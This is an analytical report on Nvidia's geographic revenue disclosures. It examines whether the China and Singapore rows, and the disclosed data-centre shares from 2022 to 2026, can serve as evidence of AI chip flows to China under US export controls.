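# Nvidia's regional revenue figures as evidence of chip flows to China

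## What Nvidia's filings say about where revenue comes from

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train and run most of the world's large AI models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China. Analysts, journalists and members of Congress have tried to work out how many still reach Chinese users, with or without a licence, but they cannot count the chips directly. Nvidia publishes its revenue by region every quarter, and many people have used the China figure as a proxy for the number of chips.

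Nvidia compiles this geographic table for investors. It sorts revenue by a fact about the company that buys from Nvidia: until mid-2025 the address on the invoice, and since then the location of the buyer's head office. Where a chip ends up is a separate matter. The newest table covers the three months to 26 July 2026, and Nvidia (2026) set the same months of the previous year beside them:

| Headquarters of the customer | Quarter to 27 July 2025 | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
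| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $32.9 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $8.9 billion | $27.0 billion |
| China (including Hong Kong) | $4.0 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Other | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $46.7 billion | $96.2 billion |

The China row covers every product Nvidia sells, and its figure depends on who placed the order. By itself, the row does not show that Chinese companies bought about twice as many AI chips as a year before.

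### The reports and the calendar

Companies listed on a US exchange report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The annual report, Form 10-K, describes the business and its risks and contains a full year's accounts, which an outside auditor checks (PwC, in Nvidia's case). The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter and its accounts are unaudited. Nvidia's geographic table appears in both, in the note on business segments.

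Companies file a 10-Q only for the first three quarters, so readers have to calculate fourth-quarter regional figures by subtracting those quarters from the annual total. The same method gives second-half figures. Nvidia's 10-K for fiscal 2026 reported $19.7 billion in the China row for the year. The first half accounted for $13.6 billion of that, which leaves $6.0 billion for the second.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so nearly all of it fell in 2025. The quarters end in late April, July, October and January, which means the third quarter of fiscal 2026 covers roughly August to October 2025. People who mistake fiscal years for calendar years can easily date a sale a year too late and place it on the wrong side of a change in the export rules. Fiscal 2027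 has 53 weeks instead of 52, and the extra week will raise revenue in the quarter ending 31 January 2027 relative to the quarter before it.

On the day it announces results, Nvidia also issues a press release and usually a commentary in which its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, explains changes in the numbers. It then holds an earnings call, where executives take questions from stock analysts. These sources are where Nvidia may give facts about particular products. On the call of 19 November 2025, Kress said that large orders from China had never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger competition there, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). On the same call, Nvidia put the quarter's sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China, at about $50 million. Readers could not have worked out that figure from the China row, which showed $6.0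 billion for the half-year that included the quarter. But Nvidia chooses which product figures to disclose and does not have to repeat them the next quarter.

The press release also includes a forecast for the next quarter. In both August and November 2026, Nvidia's forecast assumed no data centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). ("Compute" here means processors and the systems around them, as opposed to networking equipment.) This planning assumption is not evidence that sales were nil, because any sales that occur come on top of the forecast.

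On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, but it did not file its quarterly report (10-Q) that day, as it normally does. *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026) explains that large companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file. On 4 December, Nvidia notified the SEC that it would be late because of material weaknesses, which are flaws in financial checks serious enough to let a significant error through. *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected to file within a five-day extension and knew of no misstatement in its published accounts. However, Nvidia no longer stands by its earlier assessments of its controls, and *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that PwC's opinion on those controls no longer holds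 either. The older geographic tables therefore stand as published, but readers have less assurance that they are accurate than when they first used them.

### What the accounting rule requires

US accounting standards require Nvidia to report some of its revenue by geography. The rule is in Topic 280 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 280), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, maintains for American companies. A listed company must report its revenue from its home country and its combined revenue from all foreign countries. It must also report revenue from an individual foreign country separately if the amount is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor. The standard sets no percentage threshold, so the company has to judge what is material.

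The company must also disclose how it assigned revenue to countries, but it may choose whether to go by invoice address, delivery address or the customer's headquarters. According to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026), John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, accepted in December 2026 that the rules allow classification by headquarters, even as he criticised how Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had described the table. Stark also said that the location of a customer's headquarters does not by itself show where a chip ended up.

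The choice of basis can greatly change the regional figures. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia first reported 50% of its revenue as coming from outside the United States, based on invoice addresses. It later reported 30% for the same sales, based on customers' headquarters.

ASC 280 also requires a company to disclose the share of revenue from any customer that accounts for 10% or more, though it may withhold the customer's name. That share is sometimes enough to work out where the customer is headquartered. In fiscal 2026, a single customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $47.5 billion. The Taiwan row for the year came to $42.3 billion, the China row to $19.7 billion and "Other" to $4.3 billion. Each is smaller than that customer's purchases, so its head office must be in the United States. The table doesn't show where the customer installed or resold what it bought.

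### Five places for one chip

Nvidia divides its buyers into direct and indirect customers. Direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself, include server makers, distributors, graphics card makers, system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations), cloud companies and some AI developers. Indirect customers, which get Nvidia's products through a direct customer, include cloud companies, AI developers, ordinary businesses and public bodies. The same company can buy both ways.

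Nvidia describes server makers and distributors in its 10-K as partners that help bring its products to market. A typical AI chip leaves Nvidia's hands, goes into a server at somebody else's factory and only then travels to a data centre, perhaps with a reseller in between. Five places can therefore all differ for one chip:

- the billing location, to which Nvidia addresses the invoice;
- the headquarters of the direct customer;
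- the shipping location, to which Nvidia sends the product;
- the headquarters of the final user, whose work the chip does;
- the data centre where the chip runs.

Nvidia has used only two of these in its table. It assigned revenue by billing location through the quarter that ended in July 2025, and by the direct customer's headquarters from the next quarter on. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, traced the switch through the wording of the two 10-Qs.

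A billing address is a weak guide to where goods go, because a multinational can have every bill sent to one finance office and the hardware sent anywhere. Nvidia's customers centralised billing in Singapore, which accounted for 18% of fiscal 2025 revenue by billing location but less than 2% by shipments, according to the 10-K footnote that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) quoted in a letter to Huang. The newer basis, customer headquarters, is harder to move but no better as a guide to where goods go. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that even Huang conflated the two, telling senators on 3 December 2026 that the newer basis helped shareholders understand where chips "were being shipped to". Directly above the table in its July 2026 report, Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from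 the headquarters location.

Export law uses a different test from either of Nvidia's two bases. For the most powerful chips, whether a US licence is required depends on the destination country and, since October 2023, also on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for such chips even if the chips are going to Malaysia. Where a sale appears in Nvidia's table therefore does not show whether it was lawful.

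### An invented order

Suppose a Chinese internet company with its head office in Beijing wants AI servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Its subsidiary in Singapore orders them from a Taiwanese manufacturer. The manufacturer buys the chips from Nvidia, has the invoice sent to its office in Taipei and the chips to its plant nearby, builds the servers and ships them to Malaysia. (Leave aside whether the chips need a licence; the bookkeeping is the same.)

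Nvidia's direct customer here is the manufacturer, and the Singapore subsidiary is an indirect customer. The revenue falls in the Taiwan row on both the billing and headquarters bases, so the table does not link the sale to China, Singapore or Malaysia.

If a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary buys complete systems directly from Nvidia for delivery to Malaysia, the billing basis puts the sale in the Singapore row. On the headquarters basis, the row depends on whether Nvidia uses the parent's headquarters or the subsidiary's, which its note to the table does not specify. If Nvidia uses the parent's, the sale belongs in the China row, even though the servers never enter China. If it uses the subsidiary's, the sale belongs in "Other", since Singapore no longer has a row. The China figures rose when Nvidia recast earlier years on the headquarters basis, which fits the first reading better.

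If the Taiwanese manufacturer is again the buyer but the finished servers go to Shenzhen instead, the revenue stays in the Taiwan row on both bases.

| | Manufacturer buys; servers go to Malaysia | Subsidiary buys; servers go to Malaysia | Manufacturer buys; servers go to Shenzhen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing location | Taiwan | Singapore | Taiwan |
| Headquarters of direct customer | Taiwan | China (if Nvidia counts the parent) | Taiwan |
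| Nvidia's shipping location | Taiwan | Malaysia | Taiwan |
| Headquarters of final user | China | China | China |
| Data centre | Malaysia | Malaysia | China |

The two orders that run through the manufacturer differ only in the last line. A table by shipping location would not separate them either, because Nvidia ships only to the plant in Taiwan and the manufacturer ships the chips onward. The subsidiary could also buy directly and have Nvidia deliver to Shenzhen. On the billing basis, that sale would have counted as Singapore revenue, although the chips went straight to China.

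The example also depends on where the customer chooses to be invoiced. If the manufacturer had asked to be invoiced at a Singapore office instead of in Taipei, the first order would have appeared under Singapore on the billing basis, even though the chips, the buyer and the user would have been the same.

Nvidia has published one estimate of where the manufacturers' end customers are. In the fiscal 2026 10-K, it attributed 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. It did not break down the other 24%. If all $42.3 billion in the Taiwan row had been data centre revenue, that 24% would be about $10.2 billion, the most that Chinese companies could have bought through Taiwanese direct customers that year. This limit is valid only if Nvidia knows who the end customers are. A buyer in Europe secretly acting for somebody in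 China would be counted in the 76%.

### The controls and the chips

The US controls cover only Nvidia's data centre chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia has responded to new limits more than once by releasing a weaker model for the Chinese market. In the model names, A stands for the Ampere generation of chips and H for its successor, Hopper.

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricts sales of the A100 and H100 to China; Nvidia offers the A800 and, in 2023, the H800, both with slower links between chips.
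- October 2023: tighter rules catch the A800 and H800 as well; Nvidia designs the H20, which has far less computing power than the H100.
- April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China; in August it begins to grant some.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, a Hopper chip at full strength, to approved customers in China; licences for small amounts follow.

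### What else is in the China row

Most of Nvidia's products fall outside those four entries, including GeForce cards for video games, GPUs for design workstations, networking equipment and computers for cars. The China row also includes sales of these products. Worldwide, Nvidia took in $16.0 billion from gaming in fiscal 2026, $3.2 billion from workstation products and $2.3 billion from the car industry. Networking brought in another $31.4 billion, which Nvidia counts as part of its data centre business. Data centre compute, the category that contains the controlled chips, brought in $162.4 billion, or about 75% of all revenue.

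That 75% is a poor guide to China, where compute probably makes up a much smaller share of sales than it does worldwide, because the controls restrict compute sales and leave gaming cards and car computers largely alone. Nvidia does not disclose the Chinese share. It reports revenue by region and revenue by market, but not revenue by market within each region. Since early 2026 it has also published less detail by market, combining gaming, workstation and car products in a single figure, Edge Computing, which was $7.2 billion worldwide in the quarter to July 2026.

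Some of the goods in the China row leave China. A graphics card maker in Shenzhen or Hong Kong buys GPUs from Nvidia, mounts them on circuit boards and may sell the finished cards anywhere. When Nvidia reports revenue by customer headquarters, it counts the whole purchase as revenue from China.

Diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country that the export rules do not allow, creates no discrepancy in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia books the revenue when its direct customer takes control of the goods, and a later resale does not reverse the entry. If a server maker in California sells machines to a front company that sends them on to China, the revenue from the chips stays in the United States row. The China row can therefore fall while the number of chips that reach China holds steady or grows. A jump in another row is just as hard to interpret, since a legitimate boom in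 data centre construction would produce the same figures.

Nvidia's own knowledge is similarly limited. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. Even if he is right, chips could still have reached China through a reseller Nvidia trusted or an indirect customer it never dealt with.

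## The A800 and H800: China's share of data centre revenue, 2022 to early 2024

Nvidia does not split its China revenue by product, but in 2023 and early 2024 it disclosed China's share of its data centre revenue. For most of that time it was selling two AI chips made for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. Outsiders could use the share to track sales of China-specific chips for the first time, though only roughly.

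### The notice of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in an SEC filing, partly reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to 30 October, published two days before the notice, included about $400 million of possible sales to China that might now need a licence.

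Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million. Nvidia said the sales were at risk only if customers did not want its alternative products or if the government did not grant licences, according to finanzen.at (2022). Nvidia was already trying to meet Chinese orders with chips the rule did not cover. One candidate was the A30, a slower data centre GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). The $400 million was therefore an upper limit on what Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter, not an estimate of everything Chinese data centres bought.

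Nvidia reported $1.1 billion in revenue from China for that quarter, 38% below the average of the previous two quarters. The slump in graphics cards probably explains much of the fall, since Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% worldwide on the same comparison, while its data centre revenue rose slightly. The date of the notice makes the licence rule another possible cause, but the China figure alone isn't enough to separate the two.

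### Two chips made to fit the rule

The 2022 rule set one threshold for a chip's peak performance and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's 10-K for fiscal 2024 described the rule as covering future chips that reached both thresholds (Nvidia, 2024). Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing the links between chips and leaving their computing power largely unchanged, as it did with the A800 and H800. Slower links matter most when a developer trains a large model across thousands of chips, which have to exchange data constantly.

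Nvidia published no revenue figure for either chip, so estimates of their sales have to start from the percentages it gave for China.

### The 20 to 25% disclosure

On its August 2023 earnings call, Nvidia said Chinese demand was within the "historical range" of 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue, including networking, according to the transcript on the trading platform Moomoo.

New US rules on 17 October extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800, the smaller L4, L40 and L40S data centre chips, and the RTX 4090 gaming card. They also covered many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. In Kress's commentary on 21 November, Nvidia said that sales of the newly restricted products to "China and other affected destinations" had made up about 20% to 25% of data centre revenue over the past few quarters. It expected those sales to fall sharply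 in the quarter to January 2024.

The August and November ranges are identical, but the August range covers all data centre products in China alone, while the November range adds other countries and leaves out products that still needed no licence. The November range is the better guide to revenue from the A800 and H800. Nvidia reported that it had received no licences to ship restricted products to China, so A100s and H100s should make up little or none of the Chinese part. That leaves the A800, the H800 and the three smaller chips, one of which, the L40S, had only just begun to bring in revenue.

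Either version of the share is better evidence about AI chips than the China row, because data centre revenue excludes the gaming cards and other products in that row. However, a share can fall while sales rise. Nvidia's data centre sales to China more than doubled, from about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $6.7 billion in fiscal 2024, but China's share of data centre revenue fell from 19% to 14% because Nvidia's total data centre sales more than tripled.

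### One quarter in dollars

The third quarter of fiscal 2024, which ended on 29 October 2023, was the last before the new rules took hold. Nvidia's 10-Q for that quarter lists $4.0 billion in revenue for China. China revenue was $10.3 billion for the full year and $8.4 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $1.9 billion for the fourth quarter. Nvidia first published these figures by billing location and later recast fiscal 2024 by customer headquarters.

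| | Quarter to 29 October 2023 | Quarter to 28 January 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre revenue, worldwide | $14.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Share Nvidia disclosed | 20–25% (China and other affected destinations) | Mid-single digit (China alone) |
| Share in dollars | $2.9–3.6 billion | $0.7–1.1 billion, if the share was 4–6% |
| China row | $4.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| China row as a share of total revenue | 22% | 9% |

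The 22% in the last line is easy to confuse with the 20–25% in the second line. The 22% is a share of all Nvidia's revenue and covers every product billed to China. The 20–25% is a share of data centre revenue and covers only restricted products, some of which went to other countries.

Nvidia did not say how much those other countries contributed, but its annual figures allow an estimate. China's 14% of fiscal 2024 data centre revenue comes to about $6.7 billion. If China supplied 5% in the final quarter, that quarter accounts for $0.9 billion, which leaves $5.7 billion for the first nine months. Worldwide data centre revenue in those nine months was $29.1 billion, so China's share was just under 20%. Nvidia rounded its percentages, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18% to 21%.

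China's share alone is thus near the bottom of the 20–25% range. The other destinations would account for the rest, between zero and about five percentage points of data centre revenue. Five points was worth a little over $0.7 billion in the October quarter. The other destinations' share could have been somewhat larger if China also bought many data centre products that the new rules did not restrict, such as networking equipment, because the 14% includes those products and the 20–25% does not.

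The geographic table gives a reason to doubt the top of that estimate. Nvidia billed only $753 million in the quarter to all countries outside the United States, Taiwan, China and Singapore, a group that includes Europe and Japan as well as the Gulf states and Vietnam. This is not a firm limit, because a Gulf customer could have had its invoices sent to one of the four places with their own rows in the table.

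If China's share in the October quarter matched its nine-month average, it bought about $2.9 billion of Nvidia's data centre products that quarter. The A800 and H800 presumably made up most of that. Converting the revenue into a number of chips would require prices, which are covered in "From H20 revenue to a count of chips".

The estimate also fits the China row. Subtracting $2.9 billion from the row's $4.0 billion leaves about $1.2 billion for gaming cards and other products (the unrounded figures give slightly more than $1.1 billion). The same subtraction for the January quarter leaves about $1.0 billion. Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue was $2.9 billion in both quarters, so this small change in the remainder is roughly what one would expect. The check is loose because Nvidia did not state how it decided which data centre sales counted as sales to China. An order for a Chinese customer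 that Nvidia billed to Taipei, for example, might count towards the share but not the row.

### The fall after October 2023

In Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*, Kress wrote that data centre sales to China had fallen significantly because of the US licensing requirements. Fortune (2024) reported that she put China's share of data centre revenue at a "mid-single-digit percentage" and suggested it would be similar in the quarter to April 2024.

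By the estimates above, data centre sales to China fell by about two thirds, from $2.9 billion to $0.9 billion. Revenue in the China row fell by only about half, because it also includes gaming cards and other products, which kept selling. Anyone who used that row to judge the effect of the rules on AI chip sales would have underestimated the effect.

The $0.9 billion should contain no A800s or H800s, since Nvidia had no licence to ship them. Nvidia reported in its 10-K that it had begun to send China alternative products "in small volumes", and networking equipment and weaker chips probably made up the rest. The products behind China's share of data centre revenue therefore changed in October 2023. If the alternatives were weaker, as the rules intended, each dollar of that revenue bought less computing power after the change.

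Nvidia's total revenue did not show the drop in sales to China. Data centre revenue rose 27% in the January quarter because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply. Their purchases did not fully make up for the lost sales. Kress said the forecast for that quarter would have been higher without the new rules (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*).

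### Buying ahead of a deadline

Customers who expect a ban have a reason to buy early. If they do, revenue in the last quarter before the ban includes purchases they would otherwise have made later, and the drop afterwards is steeper than the change in their needs. Early buying distorts any estimate of how many chips China buys in a normal quarter, but it matters much less to an estimate of how many China has, because the chips count towards that total whether they arrive early or late.

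The jump in the China row is weak evidence that buyers there were hurrying to beat a deadline, because revenue jumped in all regions. The row averaged $2.2 billion in the first two quarters of fiscal 2024, then rose 86% to $4.0 billion just as the new rules came out. On the same comparison, Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue doubled. The China row rose only from 21% of total revenue to 22%, and Nvidia described the contribution of China and the other affected destinations as consistent over several quarters.

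These figures do not rule out early buying either. The 20–25% range is wide enough that an extra $0.7 billion in the October quarter could go unnoticed. Chinese companies may also have been buying ahead all year, after seeing in 2022 how suddenly the rules could change. If so, the steady share was itself inflated. Nvidia was also short of supply, so its revenue reflected how much each customer received, and a rush of orders could have had little effect on it.

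The timing of the rules left little time for a last-minute surge in purchases. The 2022 licence requirement took effect the day the government notified Nvidia. The government announced the 2023 rules on 17 October and, on 23 October, made them effective at once for the A800, the H800 and three other chips, which gave buyers six days to take delivery. Anyone who bought ahead of the 2023 rules must have done most of their buying before the announcement, because they expected new rules.

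In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year and a further $4 billion of Nvidia GPUs for delivery in 2024, partly because they feared new controls. At the end of October the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had completed its 2023 deliveries of advanced AI chips to China and had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders early.

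The reports suggest why Chinese companies bought the chips, which revenue figures cannot show. But the reported orders are a poor basis for estimating the dollar value of what arrived, since an order does not count as revenue until Nvidia fills it. The $1 billion for 2023 is much less than the roughly $5.7 billion of data centre products that China appears to have bought in the first nine months of the fiscal year, so these orders can account for only part of those sales. Most of the $4 billion for 2024 probably never became revenue, at least not as A800s or H800s, because of the October rules. Adding the reported orders to Nvidia's revenue would count some chips twice and include others that Nvidia never delivered.

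Companies that had stocked up could buy less in the January quarter, which may have deepened the fall, but the licence requirement is enough to explain it. Nvidia could no longer ship the products that had supplied most of its Chinese data centre revenue, and Kress did not expect their replacements to help much that quarter. China's mid-single-digit share therefore reflects what Nvidia could legally sell there. It does not measure how many chips Chinese companies wanted or how many they obtained through sellers in other countries.

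## Singapore's share of billed revenue, 2023 to 2025

When Nvidia's data centre sales to China collapsed after October 2023, people who suspected that restricted chips were still getting there began to look at its revenue figures for other places. Singapore stood out because the revenue billed there rose tenfold, from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, while Nvidia's total revenue rose not quite fivefold.

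### The series by quarter

The series below starts in early 2022 because Nvidia's report for the quarter to April 2023 included a Singapore row with figures for that quarter and the same quarter of 2022. It ends in July 2025, after which Nvidia removed the Singapore row (see "The change from billing address to headquarters"). The January figures and the July 2022 figure come from subtraction. Percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue.

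| Fiscal year | Quarter to April | Quarter to July | Quarter to October | Quarter to January | Full year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $454m (5%) | $973m (15%) | $536m (9%) | $325m (5%) | $2,288m (8%) |
| 2024 | $762m (11%) | $1,042m (8%) | $2,702m (15%) | $2,325m (11%) | $6,831m (11%) |
| 2025 | $4,037m (16%) | $5,622m (19%) | $7,697m (22%) | $6,328m (16%) | $23,684m (18%) |
| 2026 | $9,017m (20%) | $10,156m (22%) | – | – | – |

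Singapore passed China to become Nvidia's third-largest location by billed revenue in the quarter to January 2024. It passed Taiwan in the quarter to October 2024 and stayed second, behind the United States, until Nvidia stopped listing it separately.

The October 2023 figure was the first to attract wide notice. NBC Washington carried a report that 15% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue had come from Singapore, which an analyst said was probably because the country has many data centres. Data Center Dynamics compared spending per head in Singapore, the United States and China, and quoted a reader who pointed out that Nvidia's table lists revenue by billing location. The reader was right, but at that point Nvidia had published nothing about where the goods billed to Singapore went.

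### How Nvidia's wording changed

In a note in its April 2023 report, Nvidia explained that it allocated revenue by billing location and that the end customer might be somewhere else. Its *Segment Information* note for October 2023 said only that revenue was allocated by billing location. Neither note singled out Singapore.

By the quarter to July 2024, Nvidia had added Singapore as an example, writing that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went to other places and that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". An anonymous analyst who posts as kakashiii111 dates this addition to the first quarterly report of 2024. The analyst had been asking about the Singapore revenue line since December 2023. Nvidia repeated the sentence in its report for the quarter to October 2024.

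In its 10-K for fiscal 2025, filed on 26 February 2025, Nvidia renamed the table "Geographic Revenue based upon Customer Billing Location". In a footnote to the Singapore row, it attributed the row's size to centralised invoicing and said that products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Nvidia had previously called shipments to Singapore "insignificant", but now put them at less than 2% of total revenue. That is at most $2.6 billion, or 11% of what Nvidia billed there.

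Three months later Nvidia kept the sentence about invoicing, left out the shipment figure and added a claim about who the customers were.

### The 99% statement

In a footnote to its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April, Nvidia wrote that American customers had placed the orders behind more than 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute" revenue it billed to Singapore. Nvidia repeated the claim for the July quarter and extended it to the first half of the fiscal year. The fiscal 2025 10-K contains no such statement, so the 99% figure does not cover the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore that year.

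"Controlled Data Center compute" means products in two export control classes, 3A090.a and 4A090.a. In the April report, Nvidia also listed examples: the A100, A800, H100, H200, H800, B100, B200, GB200, L4, L40S and RTX 6000 Ada. In the July report, it gave only the two classes.

The H20 almost certainly falls outside the 99% in both quarters. Its absence from the examples is weak evidence, because the April list was explicitly incomplete, but the licensing history also suggests that it was excluded. Chips in class 3A090.a had needed a licence for China since October 2023, yet Nvidia sold the H20 there without one until April 2025. The government then imposed a licence requirement through a separate notice that referred to the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. The statement also leaves out Nvidia's other products, including gaming cards and networking equipment sold separately.

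Nvidia billed $19.2 billion to Singapore in the half-year. Even if all of that had been for controlled compute, the statement implies that orders for it from customers based outside the United States would have come to less than $192 million.

The sentence concerns who placed the order. If an American server maker orders chips, has the invoice sent to its Singapore office and sells the finished servers to a reseller in Asia, the order can count towards the 99% wherever the servers end up. The sentence therefore does not support Zuhair's conclusion, in *NVIDIA's Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S*, that it excluded the possibility of AI chips going from Singapore to China.

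The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026) reported that Nvidia had relatively few internal checks for vetting customers and tracking sales to keep its chips out of China. That is a reason to doubt conclusions about the chips' final users drawn from the 99% figure. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the figure itself, since Nvidia knows who orders from it.

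### The scrutiny after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models. Many people in Washington asked which chips DeepSeek had used and how it had got them. Bloomberg reported at the end of the month that US officials were looking into whether the company had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Singapore made up 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest regional figures then available, those for October 2024.

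Tan See Leng, Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry, said that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's total revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). He said the remaining revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

Nvidia gave its figure of "less than 2%" a week later. The two figures are compatible because both are upper limits, and either one shows that Singapore's own data centres could not explain its share of billed revenue. Neither figure shows where the other goods went. Even one per cent of Nvidia's revenue was $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The section "Megaspeed: one Singapore customer and the regional totals" discusses Singapore's investigations of particular companies, which began around the same time.

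American politicians kept citing the billing figures after the Singapore row had gone from Nvidia's revenue table. At the Senate hearing of December 2026, Senator Dave McCormick told Huang that Singapore revenue had grown from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, about twice as fast as the company. His arithmetic was right. When other senators cited the 22% share for the July 2025 quarter, Huang replied, "It has never been 22 percent", according to IANS. Nvidia's footnote for that quarter gives 22%. Huang's answer makes sense only as a statement about where chips went, but the senators were citing a share of revenue by billing location.

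### Testing the explanations

People have offered four main explanations for Singapore's billed revenue, and several can be true at once. They differ in where Nvidia would ship the goods and how that revenue would grow.

| Explanation | Where Nvidia would ship | How the row would grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US cloud companies centralise their invoices | Server factories and data centres, few of them in Singapore | With American cloud spending, and in jumps when a customer moves its billing |
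| Makers of gaming cards are billed there | Card factories | With Nvidia's gaming revenue |
| Chinese companies buy through Singapore subsidiaries | China, for products allowed there; otherwise server factories or data centres abroad | With H20 sales, and more slowly once they stop |
| Front companies divert restricted chips | Addresses in Singapore or nearby, or a server maker's factory | Faster after each tightening of the rules |

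The low shipment share is weaker evidence than Nvidia and the Singapore government suggested. It is evidence against a scheme in which Nvidia delivers large numbers of chips to warehouses in Singapore. But it would be the same whether the customer billed in Singapore was an American cloud company or a Chinese internet company, as long as the goods were shipped elsewhere.

Sales of gaming chips are too small to explain much of the revenue billed to Singapore. Zuhair named Zotac, Manli and Inno3D as card makers with production in the region, and some of their purchases may well be included in the Singapore figure. But Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025, less than half of the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore. Gaming revenue also grew much more slowly, rising 9% in fiscal 2025 while revenue billed to Singapore grew to three and a half times its previous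 size.

The best-supported explanation for Singapore's share is central invoicing by American companies. Huang told the senators that technology companies put billing and procurement offices in Singapore because of its tax treaties. Stronger evidence comes from Nvidia's later recasting of its revenue by customer headquarters. For the quarter to July 2025, that change raised the United States figure from $23.5 billion to $32.9 billion. The $9.4 billion increase is nearly as large as the whole Singapore figure. The only other figure large enough to supply most of it was Taiwan's, which grew slightly. This is the shift one would expect if most of the revenue billed to Singapore came from American customers.

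The uneven growth is also consistent with central invoicing. Singapore revenue fell 14% in the quarter to January 2024, while revenue billed to the United States nearly doubled. A year later Singapore revenue fell again, by 18%, as Chen noted in *Nvidia's global chessboard*, and United States revenue rose 35%. A few large customers moving orders between their American and Singaporean offices could produce this pattern, but so could other things, such as a difference in who received new products first. Central invoicing is in any case hard to refute from growth figures, because a customer can change its invoice address at any time.

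Subsidiaries of Chinese companies probably account for a smaller but still large part of Singapore's billed revenue. For fiscal 2025, Nvidia reported $77.5 billion in revenue for the United States by customer headquarters and $61.3 billion by billing location. For China, it reported $25.0 billion by headquarters and $17.1 billion by billing location, so Chinese-headquartered customers must have had at least $7.9 billion of purchases billed outside China. Nvidia didn't publish where those purchases were billed, and some may have been counted under Taiwan or "Other". Much of the revenue was most likely billed in Singapore, since "Other" also totaled only $7.9 billion and included Europe and Japan.

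This is consistent with the 99% statement. A Chinese company could lawfully buy H20s through a Singapore subsidiary until April 2025, and those purchases would appear in the Singapore row but not in the category the 99% covers.

The timing of changes in Singapore's revenue fits poorly with diversion to China. Singapore already made up 15% of revenue in the quarter to July 2022, before the US government restricted the A100 and H100. Its share dropped to 9% and then 5% in the two quarters after the restriction. Revenue from both Singapore and China fell in the quarter after the October 2023 rules cut off the A800 and H800. Singapore revenue grew enormously from spring 2024. Diversion could explain the delay if new buyers took time to set up, but demand for AI chips was growing everywhere.

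The 99% statement makes the Singapore row an even weaker measure of diversion in 2025, because it leaves less than $192 million over six months for direct orders of controlled chips by Singaporean or other non-American customers. Any amount of diversion could still have happened further down the supply chain, and Nvidia's revenue from those chips can appear in any row. The Singapore figures are therefore consistent with extensive smuggling or with hardly any.

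### The case made by kakashiii111

The most persistent public critic of Nvidia's Singapore revenue line was kakashiii111, who later collected his X posts from 2023 to 2025 in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*. He writes that companies suddenly began billing through Singapore in late 2022, after the first export controls, and that Nvidia then reworded its filings each time somebody asked about it.

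The starting date is wrong. Nvidia billed $973 million to Singapore between May and July 2022, more than in any of the next three quarters. His complaint about the new table heading in the fiscal 2025 10-K is also weak. He accused Nvidia and its auditor, PwC, of inventing their own definition of geographic revenue, but the heading made an existing method more visible. Nvidia had described the table as based on billing location since at least April 2023.

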